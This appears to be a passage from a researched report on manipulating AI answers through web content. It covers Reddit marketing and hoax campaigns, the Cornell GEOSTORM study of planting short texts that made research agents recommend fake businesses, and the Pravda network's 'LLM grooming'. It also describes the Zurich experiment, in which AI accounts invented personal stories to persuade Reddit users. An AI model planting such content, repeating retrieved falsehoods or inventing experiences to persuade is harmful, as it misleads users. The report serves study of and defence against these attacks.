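Website owners could stop some of these comments before a crawler collects them by requiring logins, limiting how fast people can post, or using moderation tools that look for repetitive comments. Graf and colleagues note that a few software makers could make a large difference. WordPress runs nearly four fifths of the pages that let people comment without an account, and its default settings let the researchers' test comments through. Changing that default would protect many sites whose owners never think about AI.

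About three quarters of the counted pages with comment systems already appear to require an account. An attacker needs fake or hijacked accounts to comment on those pages, and the page owner has to recognise them.

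## Reddit posts written to change AI answers

In 2026, moderators, journalists and researchers described companies and pranksters using Reddit accounts to influence what AI systems tell people. All the effects they documented came from AI systems retrieving the posts, and nobody has shown that the posts changed any model's weights.

### Peptide sellers on r/biohackers

Members of the Reddit forum r/biohackers discuss supplements, experimental drugs and ways to live longer. In late May 2026, its moderators banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy and moved both subjects into weekly threads. Peptides are mostly injectable compounds, some of which are approved drugs and others of which have never been through a human trial.

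The moderators said "companies are using us for AEO", according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. AEO, or AI-engine optimisation, means writing material in the hope that AI systems will repeat it. Marketers also call it GEO, for generative engine optimisation.

PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) quotes a moderator on two versions of the practice. In the simpler one, a seller or a paid recruit recommends a product in a thread, which the moderator considered ordinary marketing. In the other, someone asks a broad question, such as whether vitamin D deserves the hype. Many honest members reply, and an agency's accounts then mention a brand in the discussion. The moderator believes AI systems favour such threads because they are so active.

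Jacobs explains in *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts* that the accounts involved look like typical members because they have posted on other subjects. Some belong to real people whom the companies pay. The moderators described synthetic and paid accounts but did not mention hijacked ones.

A moderator gave another example to 404 Media for its later article *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Someone who seemed to be an ordinary member asked for advice about high cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app for tracking peptide doses. After the thread got replies, the poster added a link to the app, supposedly because people kept asking for it. The moderator suspected the app's makers were behind it and deleted the thread.

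The moderators are well placed to recognise a campaign in their own forum, but they can't see how often it changes a chatbot's answer. The best evidence that these campaigns work comes from people who sell them. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM promotes brands this way, said that ChatGPT had cited some of the company's Reddit posts within a day of their being posted, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Pretraining takes far longer than a day, so ChatGPT must have found those posts by searching. Reddit has since removed some of them.

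Ahmed and RedRover, a firm that advertises "an army of agents" writing blog and Reddit posts, both have an interest in making their services sound effective. A chatbot can also cite a post without recommending the brand. Showing that a campaign worked would require asking the chatbot the same questions before and after the posts went up, and checking whether it had become more likely to suggest the brand.

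### A president's death from rabies

Another Reddit group tries to mislead AI systems for fun. It started in January and had 46,000 followers by August 2026, according to Gray (2026) in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*. Gray calls the group r/poison, but its name is evidently r/poisonai, the name used by Dellinger (2026) in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* and by two incident databases.

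One of the group's favourite false stories was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. According to a post that Gray quotes, Vance had also infected Donald Trump, who had died on 7 June 2026. Trump had supposedly let himself be bitten because Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had promised that the bite would give him superpowers. By 25 June, the AI summary at the top of DuckDuckGo's search results was presenting Trump's death as fact.

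AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the summary cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report, not Reddit. According to a fact-checker whose article the database summarises, WKNA49 had picked up the story from the Reddit group and presented it as news. Blocking Reddit as a source would therefore not have prevented the answer. PPC Land reports that Google has been the only search engine with access to recent Reddit posts since July 2024, which may be why DuckDuckGo found the story elsewhere.

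The wording of the search also helped produce the false answer. In a screenshot of the answer, the user had typed "when did trump die of rabies", which assumes the death happened and would match hardly any accurate pages. Gray writes that the summary also appeared when people asked whether the president was dead. That would be a more serious failure, because someone who had never heard of the hoax might ask that question.

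DuckDuckGo's Search Assist probably took the false story from web pages it retrieved, not from its model's training data. DuckDuckGo explains on its help pages that the feature scans the web for relevant pages and writes an answer from them. The answer also appeared less than three weeks after the supposed death, which leaves very little time for pretraining and release. DuckDuckGo, which said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, soon fixed the result. That would have been harder if the claim had been in the model's weights. Some accounts still describe the incident as if the model had learned the story. Gray writes that the model "absorbed" it, and OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated summary, refers to "poisoned training or input data".

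The group's members seem to be mostly real people who know it is a joke, so this was more like the case of the freelancers with marked résumés than a Sybil attack. Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, told Gray that this kind of poisoning works much like AEO, and that what people call it depends on their perspective.

### Thirteen words in a search result

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) measures how much a short planted text can change an AI system's answers. The researchers, from Cornell Tech, studied deep-research agents, which run many web searches to answer a question and write a report that cites its sources. Three of the agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, are open, so the researchers could see every page the agents retrieved.

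The researchers gave the agents 176 questions on 11 subjects, such as how to cancel an internet contract and where to find Mexican food near Austin. Many of the questions were rewordings of one another. The researchers chose subjects where people often want other users' advice and where manipulation could be profitable, so the questions are not typical of web searches.

Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users post the content, and more than half of those were on Reddit. An attacker can't predict how people will word a question or which searches an agent will run, but the same pages kept turning up. OmniThink, for example, retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products.

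The researchers considered it unethical to post fake recommendations on real sites, so they built a simulator called GEOSTORM, which sits between the agent and the search engine. For each agent and subject, they picked the user-written page that the agent had retrieved most often. Whenever the search returned that page, GEOSTORM added about 13 words to its text, recommending something that doesn't exist, such as a restaurant called Sol Azteca. If the search didn't return the page, GEOSTORM left the results unchanged.

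| Agent | Search returned the page | Report named the fake when the page was returned | Report named the fake, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The study's best-known result, 38 to 51%, is in the middle column. The last column, 22 to 37%, is how often someone asking one of these questions would have seen the fake name. It is the product of the other two columns because no report named the fake unless the search had returned the page.

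Reddit blocks the agents from opening its pages, so they normally see only the excerpt in the search results, which is about 25 words long. The planted 13-word sentence therefore made up about a third of what they read from that page. On the real web, the search engine chooses the excerpt, which might not include the planted comment.

The researchers also tested whole Reddit threads from an archive. They added about 130 words to the end of each of three threads, which were typically around 1,000 words long. The planted text was at most 4% of everything the agents read, but the fake name appeared in 30 to 53% of the reports when a search returned one of the threads. Across all questions, it appeared in 18 to 31% of the reports. The attack therefore doesn't depend on the short excerpts, although this version used ten times as many words and three pages instead of one.

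Success varied widely by subject. When the search returned the planted text, STORM's reports always mentioned a fake roadside-assistance service but never a fake cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that the model was more likely to discount claims about an unknown currency. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to write all the reports, and a newer model might be more likely to discount planted claims about the other subjects too.

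Triedman told 404 Media that language models often treat text as more likely to be accurate when it resembles the question. Zhang added that the models give a random Reddit comment almost the same weight as a government website. Neither the search engine nor the agent checked whether Sol Azteca existed. An agent that looked for the restaurant's address would have found nothing, but the same check would not expose a peptide seller that exists and has a website.

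### A compound that doesn't exist

After learning that supplement forums were already dealing with such posts, the researchers added a test about supplements. They collected Reddit questions about compounds with little good evidence behind them, reworded them, and put 460 of them to Co-STORM. The simulated attacker tried to get the agent to recommend a compound the researchers had made up.

The planted text reached the agent for 99 of the questions, and 46 reports (10% of the total) named the fake compound. The researchers call these recommendations, but they measured only whether the name appeared, so some of the 46 may have mentioned the compound with a warning.

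In the main experiment, the questions about supplements for muscle growth and weight loss were almost immune to the attack because the agents rarely found the same user-written page twice. The researchers think health authorities' websites dominated the results for weight loss. The 460 later questions came from Reddit users and concerned less established substances, which may be why Reddit threads turned up more often. This kind of attack is therefore easiest on subjects where reliable information is scarce, which are also where a bad recommendation can do the most harm.

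### Gemini and OpenAI

The researchers couldn't place GEOSTORM inside commercial agents because those agents' searches run on the companies' own servers. They could only ask the agents the same 176 questions and count the sources cited in their reports. User-written pages made up 623 of 5,157 citations (12.1%) from Google's Gemini Deep Research and three of 748 (0.4%) from OpenAI's Deep Research.

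The contrast suggests that a developer can produce research reports that rarely cite such pages. But it doesn't show that OpenAI's agent is safe, because the agent may have read Reddit threads without citing them. Outsiders can't tell whether the difference comes from the search, the choice of sources or the citation rules. OpenAI's reports also cited only about four sources each, compared with 29 for Gemini's.

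The 0.4% figure comes from one research agent and may not apply to ordinary ChatGPT searches, which had cited Ahmed's posts. Zhang and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which outsiders could easily have changed 7 to 30% of the sources cited by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. That study measured how exposed the models were and did not attempt an attack.

### Defences for the agent

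Ignoring all user-written pages would stop this attack. When the researchers blocked eight large sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, Co-STORM did not search for replacements, so it used about 10 pages per question instead of 12.5. The reports' average score, as graded by a language model, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

The researchers nevertheless conclude that blocking makes reports worse. They argue that the grades mostly reflect how well the agent writes, and don't measure the loss of the first-hand accounts that people look for on Reddit. This is plausible, since a company's website is unlikely to explain how hard it is to cancel a contract. But their measurements show only a small loss, and they didn't ask readers which reports they preferred.

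Perplexity filters, which discard the least predictable text, can catch the gibberish used in some backdoor experiments. Looking for strange wording failed completely here because a language model had written the planted sentences, and they were slightly more predictable than real users' posts. A perplexity filter would have removed honest comments and kept the planted ones.

Checking the finished report didn't work either. The researchers compared each poisoned report with a clean report on the same question, and the two were more alike than clean reports on different questions about the same subject. This comparison favors the attacker, because reports on the same question should resemble each other anyway. A fairer test would compare two clean reports on the same question. Still, one extra restaurant is unlikely to make a report stand out.

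Another option is to have a language model judge each page before the agent uses it. Judging only user-written pages would increase the agent's model calls by 7 to 11%. The researchers calculated that increase but did not measure how many planted comments the judge would catch, so they haven't shown that this defence fails.

### AI-written comments on r/changemyview

A planted comment works only as long as it stays on the page. Zhang and colleagues did not test how quickly moderators would remove one, but an earlier experiment on Reddit suggests that AI-written comments can last for months.

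Members of r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there to study how well AI can change people's minds. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reported that the experiment had run for months in the forum, which had 3.8 million members. The researchers notified the moderators, who then told the members. In *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026), Engadget wrote that the researchers "were caught", but by Ho's account they had disclosed the experiment themselves.

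The AI had been free to make up personal stories. Willison (2025) found this abhorrent and argued that it undermined the comparison with human debaters, because the experiment might show only that writers who can invent experiences argue better than those who stick to the truth, whether they are human or AI.

However, someone promoting a supplement would want to post invented experiences. Readers come to Reddit for evidence such as a stranger's story about sleeping better, which nobody else in the thread can check. The Zurich accounts show that software can supply such stories in a forum full of people looking for weak arguments. They don't show what share of AI accounts Reddit normally catches, and the company has added checks since then.

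### Removing spam and fake votes

Reddit condemned the Zurich experiment as "improper and highly unethical". Soon afterwards, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced plans to work with outside services to verify that users are human, according to Administrata's *Reddit will tighten verification to keep out human-like AI bots*. The company has also started using language models to look for coordinated behaviour from the moment someone opens an account.

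In July 2026, Reddit said its automated systems were catching about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day and cancelling nearly 2 million fake votes. It also said users saw 20% less spam in the first quarter than a year earlier, according to The Star, or than in the previous three months, according to Engadget. Reddit said it was catching more spam because its tools had improved, not because spam had increased.

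These totals don't show how much spam Reddit missed or how many honest posts it removed by mistake. At the prices in the 2022/23 study, a buyer could replace everything Reddit caught in a day for only about €3,250. Activity on Reddit may cost more, but removing posts alone is unlikely to bankrupt the people who sell them.

Votes can move a comment towards the top of a thread, where an agent that reads only part of the page is more likely to see it. Zhang and colleagues always put their planted text at the end, so real attackers with fake votes might do better than the simulation if Reddit doesn't cancel the votes in time.

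### Checking for a human

PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) describes a policy on bots that Huffman published on 25 March 2026. Accounts that use automation in permitted ways now carry an "[App]" label. If an account shows signs of automated posting, Reddit may ask whoever runs it to prove they are human. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that these requests should be rare and that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail.

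The first verification methods were Face ID and passkeys, which people use to unlock their own phones or computers. Huffman wrote that Reddit wanted to check that accounts belonged to people without learning who they were, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). Some users had threatened to leave if verification endangered their anonymity. CyberInsider's *Reddit to crack down on AI bots while protecting user anonymity* reports that Reddit considers government ID a last resort, though some countries' laws may require identity checks.

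This should make it more expensive to run a thousand accounts entirely by software. It does much less against a person paid to recommend peptides, or against members of r/poisonai, because they are human. It also falls short of proof of personhood, because if Reddit doesn't learn who passed a check, it can't tell from the check alone that the same person passed it for ten accounts. Reddit was considering World ID, a biometric system, as an alternative.

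A human can also pass the check and then have a chatbot write the posts. In March, Reddit said it would not restrict AI-assisted writing across the site and would mostly leave the matter to each community. By August, a spokesperson had told Gray that Reddit's rules prohibit AI-generated content that presents itself as human. Moderators can cite such a rule to delete a post, but they still have to recognise that the post is AI-generated.

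### Moderators and honest users

Volunteer community moderators made more than 52% of the removals on Reddit in the second half of 2025, according to The Star. Reddit gives them tools that flag likely spammers, but the r/biohackers team found current campaigns too sophisticated for tools built to catch simpler spam. One of the team's moderators said that "a lot of it has become pattern recognition."

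Moderators often read an account's earlier posts to judge whether it is genuine. This became harder when Reddit let users hide their posting histories. PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026) reports that bot farms soon took advantage of this. The feature also protects honest users, such as someone who asks about an illness in one forum and discusses work in another.

Moderators can also have interests of their own. The Star reports that, according to Ahmed, some customers in niche industries had founded and moderated their own forums, which helped them get cited by AI systems. The purpose of r/poisonai is to post false stories, so its moderators have no reason to remove them.

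The r/biohackers team worried about punishing sincere people, and a filter can do this even when its error rate is low. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 comments a day, of which 100 are planted. A filter that catches 90% of the planted comments and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones will remove 90 planted comments and 198 honest ones. The rarer planted comments are, the more honest comments the filter removes for each planted one.

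Reddit's spam defences can also catch honest companies. Search Engine Journal points out that a brand starting its own Reddit community has to create an account and fill the forum with its own posts, which looks just like spam to those defences. Restrictions could also affect ordinary users. Zhang told 404 Media that a moderator can't forbid people to recommend a good restaurant just because the comment might influence a language model.

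The weekly threads on r/biohackers apply the same rule to everyone, so no one has to judge individual members. They probably also make planted comments less useful, because a thread with a general title is less likely to match a specific question. But honest members can no longer start a discussion about their own case. Older threads about peptides are still online, and the Cornell study suggests that a few pages that keep turning up in searches matter more than the number of new pages.

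### From search results to training data

Google and OpenAI have licensed Reddit's content, so the posts that their systems retrieve today could also end up in the training data of later models. Licensed access would let a planted comment bypass web crawling and text extraction, which miss or discard many blog comments. Reddit's own removals and any later filtering by the developer would then be among the main safeguards.

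If Reddit deletes a planted comment before a developer copies the thread, the comment never enters the developer's data. If the developer copies the thread first, it can still delete the comment from its dataset later, but a model already trained on the comment would keep whatever it learned. The AI-written comments on r/changemyview were online for months, long enough for a licensee to copy them, but it is not publicly known whether any did.

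Outsiders also don't know whether Reddit gives AI developers its spam verdicts, the age of each account or the votes it has cancelled. A developer could use that information to exclude suspicious accounts or judge a user's posts together, as Meta's researchers did with trolls. If a developer received only the text, it would have to rely on the kind of wording-based filter that failed in the Cornell study.

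Even if the peptide posts reach a training set, they may be too few to matter. The Boeing and Airbus experiment used the equivalent of about 11,000 short comments to shift a small model, and fine-tuning removed most of the effect. A single brand would have trouble posting that many comments on one forum without attracting attention. But people had already written a great deal about Boeing, while a new peptide brand has few honest reviews, so fewer comments might be enough. Nobody has tested this with a brand that wasn't already in the model's training data.

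Models are less likely to learn the rabies story as fact. Text from the summer of 2026 would also include reports of what Trump did after 7 June and articles explaining the hoax, so a model trained on it might well learn that the story exists and is false.

This makes it harder to test whether Reddit posts have changed a model's weights. A researcher could first turn off the model's search so that it could answer only from its training. But a model that mentioned the rabies story might have learned about it from the news. For a peptide brand, a researcher could compare models trained before and after the campaign, but honest interest in peptides grew over the same period and could also explain a difference. The developers are in a better position because they can search their own training data for the posts and train two small models, one with the posts and one without.

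## The Pravda network and AI-run account swarms

Sellers plant recommendations on Reddit for chatbots to find. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, is accused of working on a larger scale by publishing millions of articles mainly for AI models to read. In *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, an American non-profit, named this tactic "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with text in the hope that language models will absorb or cite it. *LLM Grooming* (Danet, 2025) distinguishes a narrow sense of the term, which covers only training data, from a broad sense that also includes what a finished model looks up. Most of the evidence about the Pravda network concerns what finished models look up.

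### A network of copies

The French agency VIGINUM exposed the first of the Pravda network's sites in February 2024. A year later the American Sunlight Project counted 97 of them, aimed at countries, languages, NATO and individual leaders such as Emmanuel Macron. By 2026 there were nearly 300, according to *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026). Software produces all of their content by copying articles and posts from other pro-Russian sources and translating them.

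DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers*, a joint project with the Finnish company CheckFirst, counted more than 3.7 million articles by April 2025. The five most cited news organisations, led by the state agency TASS, accounted for at most 12% of them. Social-media accounts supplied much of the rest. On the sites for Ukraine and Moldova, the most quoted sources were all pro-Russian Telegram channels. One French-language channel was the source for 53,600 articles. It supposedly belongs to a soldier in the Russian special forces, but DFRLab could not confirm who runs it. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR found that 80% of the sources on the German site were Telegram channels, some of them run by Russian state media.

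Accounts also spread links to the finished pages. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes a sample of 2,018 posts on X from early 2025 and 1,907 links on Wikipedia, four fifths of them in Russian or Ukrainian. Nobody has shown that fake or hijacked accounts added these links. A Wikipedia editor searching for a source on a battle might well have found a Pravda page. Most of the Community Notes (user-written corrections) on X that linked to the network were written to debunk something.

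The usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, is a rough estimate. The American Sunlight Project counted what ten sites published in 48 hours, then scaled up the average of 213 articles per site to all 97 sites and a full year. One site had published more than half of the articles in the sample. The estimate was probably too low for early 2025, because the American site, which was not in the sample, published more in two days than all ten together. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, later applied the figure to 2024, for which it was probably too high. DFRLab's total for the whole period since mid-2023 is 3.7 million, so 3.6 million in 2024 would leave almost nothing for the other months. Marchl and colleagues give a figure of 6.3 million for 2025.

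### Who the sites are for

The American Sunlight Project suspected that the sites were meant for machines to read because they are hard for people to use, with no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. The group also considered that the operators might simply want to saturate the internet, or might want people to see the same claim in many places and start to believe it.

John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told Russian officials in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI", according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). The remark is good evidence that someone in Russia has thought of influencing AI models. It is weaker evidence that the Pravda network was built to do so, because a cheap automated copying operation would have clumsy pages and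 few visitors whatever its purpose.

DFRLab found that the network published more around the European elections of June 2024 and Moldova's presidential vote that November. This timing fits an effort to influence search results at least as well as an effort to influence training. An article published the week of an election can appear in search results before people vote, but pretraining a model on it would take too long.

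### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

Two studies from the spring of 2025 are the usual evidence for and against LLM grooming. Sadeghi and Blachez conducted one for NewsGuard. The other, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review.

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
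| Chatbots | Ten, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok |
| Questions | 15 false stories from the network, each worded three ways | 13 questions, each asked four times in two countries |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Cited the network | Seven of the ten chatbots did | 8% of answers |

NewsGuard's three types of prompt imitate different users. An innocent prompt asks whether something happened, a leading prompt assumes that it did, and a "malign" prompt asks for help spreading it. Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* points out that two thirds of the prompts were therefore designed to provoke falsehoods or present them as facts. The malign prompts are a useful test of whether a chatbot will help a propagandist, but a chatbot that does so hasn't necessarily been poisoned. NewsGuard did not publish its prompts,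 and its critics say it counted some cautious answers as failures.

Alyukov and colleagues asked plain questions, such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and requested a yes or no answer. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's stories. Three were about well-known claims that journalists have often debunked, such as the claim that American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine. The other five were about details found only in Pravda stories, such as the Pentagon supervising 13 such laboratories in Armenia.

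None of the 96 answers about the famous claims linked to the network, compared with 14 of 160 about NewsGuard's stories and 20 of 160 about the obscure details. The choice of chatbot mattered even more. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the network, while Copilot cited it in 28 of its 80 answers to the ten narrower questions (35%). A researcher who tested only Copilot on those questions could have reported a figure as alarming as NewsGuard's, though most of the answers that cited the network cast doubt on the claims.

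Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots link to the Pravda network because of "data voids", subjects that few reliable sources cover. A chatbot that searches for a NATO base in Odesa finds the network because hardly anyone else mentions such a base. They argue that if the grooming had worked, chatbots would have linked to the network on every kind of question.

This explanation of the links is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the network has affected any model's training. A link shows what a chatbot retrieved, and a model that had absorbed a false story in training could repeat it without linking to anything. Gemini gave 14 of the study's 21 false answers and never cited the network. Those answers could have come from other websites, from training or from invention, which the researchers admit they could not rule out.

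Data voids and manipulation can also occur together. Someone who invents an event creates a data void, because no honest reporter has covered it. Lawfare describes false stories that exploit such gaps after spreading through fringe outlets. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda network copies everything, including subjects that Western media cover thoroughly, so it does not seem to target the gaps, though it may fill them anyway.

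### The audits of 2026

Later audits have not settled the disagreement, because they also asked very different questions. Marchl and colleagues tested Claude for NewsGuard. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used claims that NewsGuard had collected but left out the malign prompts. The British think tank Demos tested claims from a different Russian outlet, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) looked for data voids.

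| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marchl and colleagues, April | Ten pro-Kremlin claims, innocent and leading wording, Claude only | 3 of 20 answers repeated the claim |
| NPR, July | 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims, neutral and leading wording, six chatbots | About three quarters of answers debunked the claim |
| Demos, July | Claims from one sanctioned Russian outlet, five models | About one in six of 3,000 answers supported them |
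| GDI, October | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, two models | About 70% of 256 answers repeated the claim |

The 70% includes answers that repeated a claim and then questioned it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. For example, when asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral once answered with a plain yes, but gave different answers when asked again.

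Marchl and colleagues saw their result as a sharp deterioration, since Claude had previously cited Russian state-affiliated sources in only 4% of similar answers. But three failures in 20 answers are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 38%. One expert they interviewed suggested that news coverage of the Pravda network may have raised its sites' search rankings by linking to them.

Unlike the other audits, NPR's also checked ordinary search engines. False claims went unchallenged least often in the chatbots' answers, more often on the first page of search results, and most often in the AI summaries above those results. Google objected that such questions are rare in real use. That objection applies to all the audits, none of which shows how often ordinary users encounter these claims.

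The language of the question also affects the answer. Policy Genome, a Ukrainian initiative, asked six models about seven Russian narratives in three languages, according to 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне*. Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, repeated the Kremlin's version in 86% of its Russian answers (six out of seven) and refused to answer 86% of the English questions. Yandex controls what Alice may say, so no outsider would need to poison the model to get these results.

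In 2025, the share of false answers in NewsGuard's general audits rose from 18% to 35%. Mezha reports that NewsGuard's Sadeghi also attributed this rise to retrieval, because chatbots now search the web when they used to decline to answer.

Blocking the sites from searches may help less than expected. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is small, but *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason. Trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages, and a blocklist missed most of the results that supported Russian propaganda because mainstream sites also carried such material.

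### Pravda pages in training data

To check whether the network has reached training data, DFRLab searched all of Common Crawl. It found 37 pages from the main English Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 had been in a single crawl of 2.16 billion pages, they would have made up one page in 54,000 before any filtering.

DFRLab nevertheless expects them to skew future models, and cites the experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. But that backdoor used a rare trigger, whereas articles about the war in Ukraine compete with a great deal of honest reporting.

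DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of the network's articles were published. But the model could complete an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about the supposed laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. Propaganda can therefore get into a model's weights, although a model that can recite an article doesn't necessarily repeat its claims when asked about the subject.

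*The Digital Poisoners*, by Brandizzi, gives a much larger count that is probably wrong. It reports nearly 2 million documents from "Pravda" domains in Common Crawl in 2024, and about 22,000 in the high-quality part of Nemotron, an NVIDIA training set. But *pravda* means "truth" in several Slavic languages, and ordinary newspapers in Slovakia and Ukraine use the name. Two thirds of the documents were in Slovak or Ukrainian, and Brandizzi's own estimate is that only 2.68% were hardcore propaganda. The inclusion of real newspapers would also explain why the high-quality part of Nemotron contained a larger share of these documents than the low-quality part.

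Openly state-run media have a bigger presence in training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million articles from state-owned or state-funded outlets in the FineWeb training sets. These articles made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 93% of them came from government-controlled outlets, up from 39% in 2013. Part of the increase occurred because independent broadcasters similar to the BBC blocked crawlers. In Uyghur, government-controlled outlets supplied about a tenth of all pages.

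Li and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Waight and colleagues further pretrained models on Chinese state-coordinated media, which made the models more favourable to the Chinese government. This is stronger evidence of an effect through training than any chatbot audit provides, but nobody has published such a test with Pravda articles.

At least one model's developers have filtered the network out of its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that they removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda sites. The network keeps adding domains, as Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025) notes, so the list of removed domains will need updating.

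### From copies to swarms

The Pravda network is fairly easy to recognise because it copies text. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of a successor that would not copy text in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Science, 2026). They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

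The accounts in an ordinary botnet follow a script, posting the same message on a schedule and liking one another's posts. A platform can catch them because independent people rarely behave so similarly. An AI-run swarm would be a Sybil attack in which each fake person has a separate character. One account might complain about fuel prices for months before mentioning a false story about Ukraine, while another argued with it and a third slowly came to agree with the first. The swarm could also test thousands of versions of the story and keep the ones that got the best response.

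Schroeder and colleagues argue that such swarms could fill the web with invented conversations, which models would absorb the next time developers trained them. They write that the threat is "not theoretical" and give the Pravda network as their example. They infer its purpose from its duplicated articles, poor interfaces and low human traffic, much as the American Sunlight Project did. Even if they are right, the network is a set of websites that copy other people's text, not a swarm, and they give no evidence that it has changed a model.

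Deduplication would catch fewer of a swarm's comments than of the Pravda network's copies, and believable account histories would help the swarm get past moderators. But most planted comments are lost before training anyway, and the elaborate identities would not influence a model trained on text without its authors' names.

Schroeder and colleagues are also cautious about what earlier campaigns achieved. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues add that the operation may also have aimed to spread distrust, and that the cost and speed of its human workers limited it. They think AI could remove those limits, though cheaper posts would not necessarily reach more people. A small human audience matters less if the aim is to get into training data, since a crawler may collect a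 page that nobody reads.

### Detecting coordination without judging content

As a first defence, Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously monitor accounts for statistically unusual coordination, with public audits. Platforms would check whether accounts act independently, without having to decide whether their posts are true. The Pravda network would be easy to detect because the same article appears on dozens of its sites.

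Swarms would be harder to detect. As the researchers acknowledge, real grassroots movements also come in sudden bursts, and an attacker could train a swarm to imitate one. Some people may openly use a personal AI to join debates in a foreign language, and a detector might flag them too. A government could also misuse the power to decide which movements are inauthentic.

They suggest offering users optional "AI shields", which would label or hide posts that probably come from a swarm. But a swarm could file false reports to get its opponents labelled. They also discuss official AI agents that would answer propaganda with clearly marked counter-messages. They call this idea perhaps the most perilous, since a government could use such agents against its critics.

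They consider stronger proof of identity one of the most promising ways to make manipulation expensive, but "no panacea", because it has the same drawbacks as proof of personhood. To reduce these drawbacks, platforms could let people post anonymously after verifying their identity, and repeat the check periodically to catch accounts that have changed hands.

Someone would also have to force platforms to act, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that platforms sell to advertisers. Schroeder and colleagues suggest barring noncompliant platforms from app stores and advertising markets. They expect resistance from politicians, who are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information.
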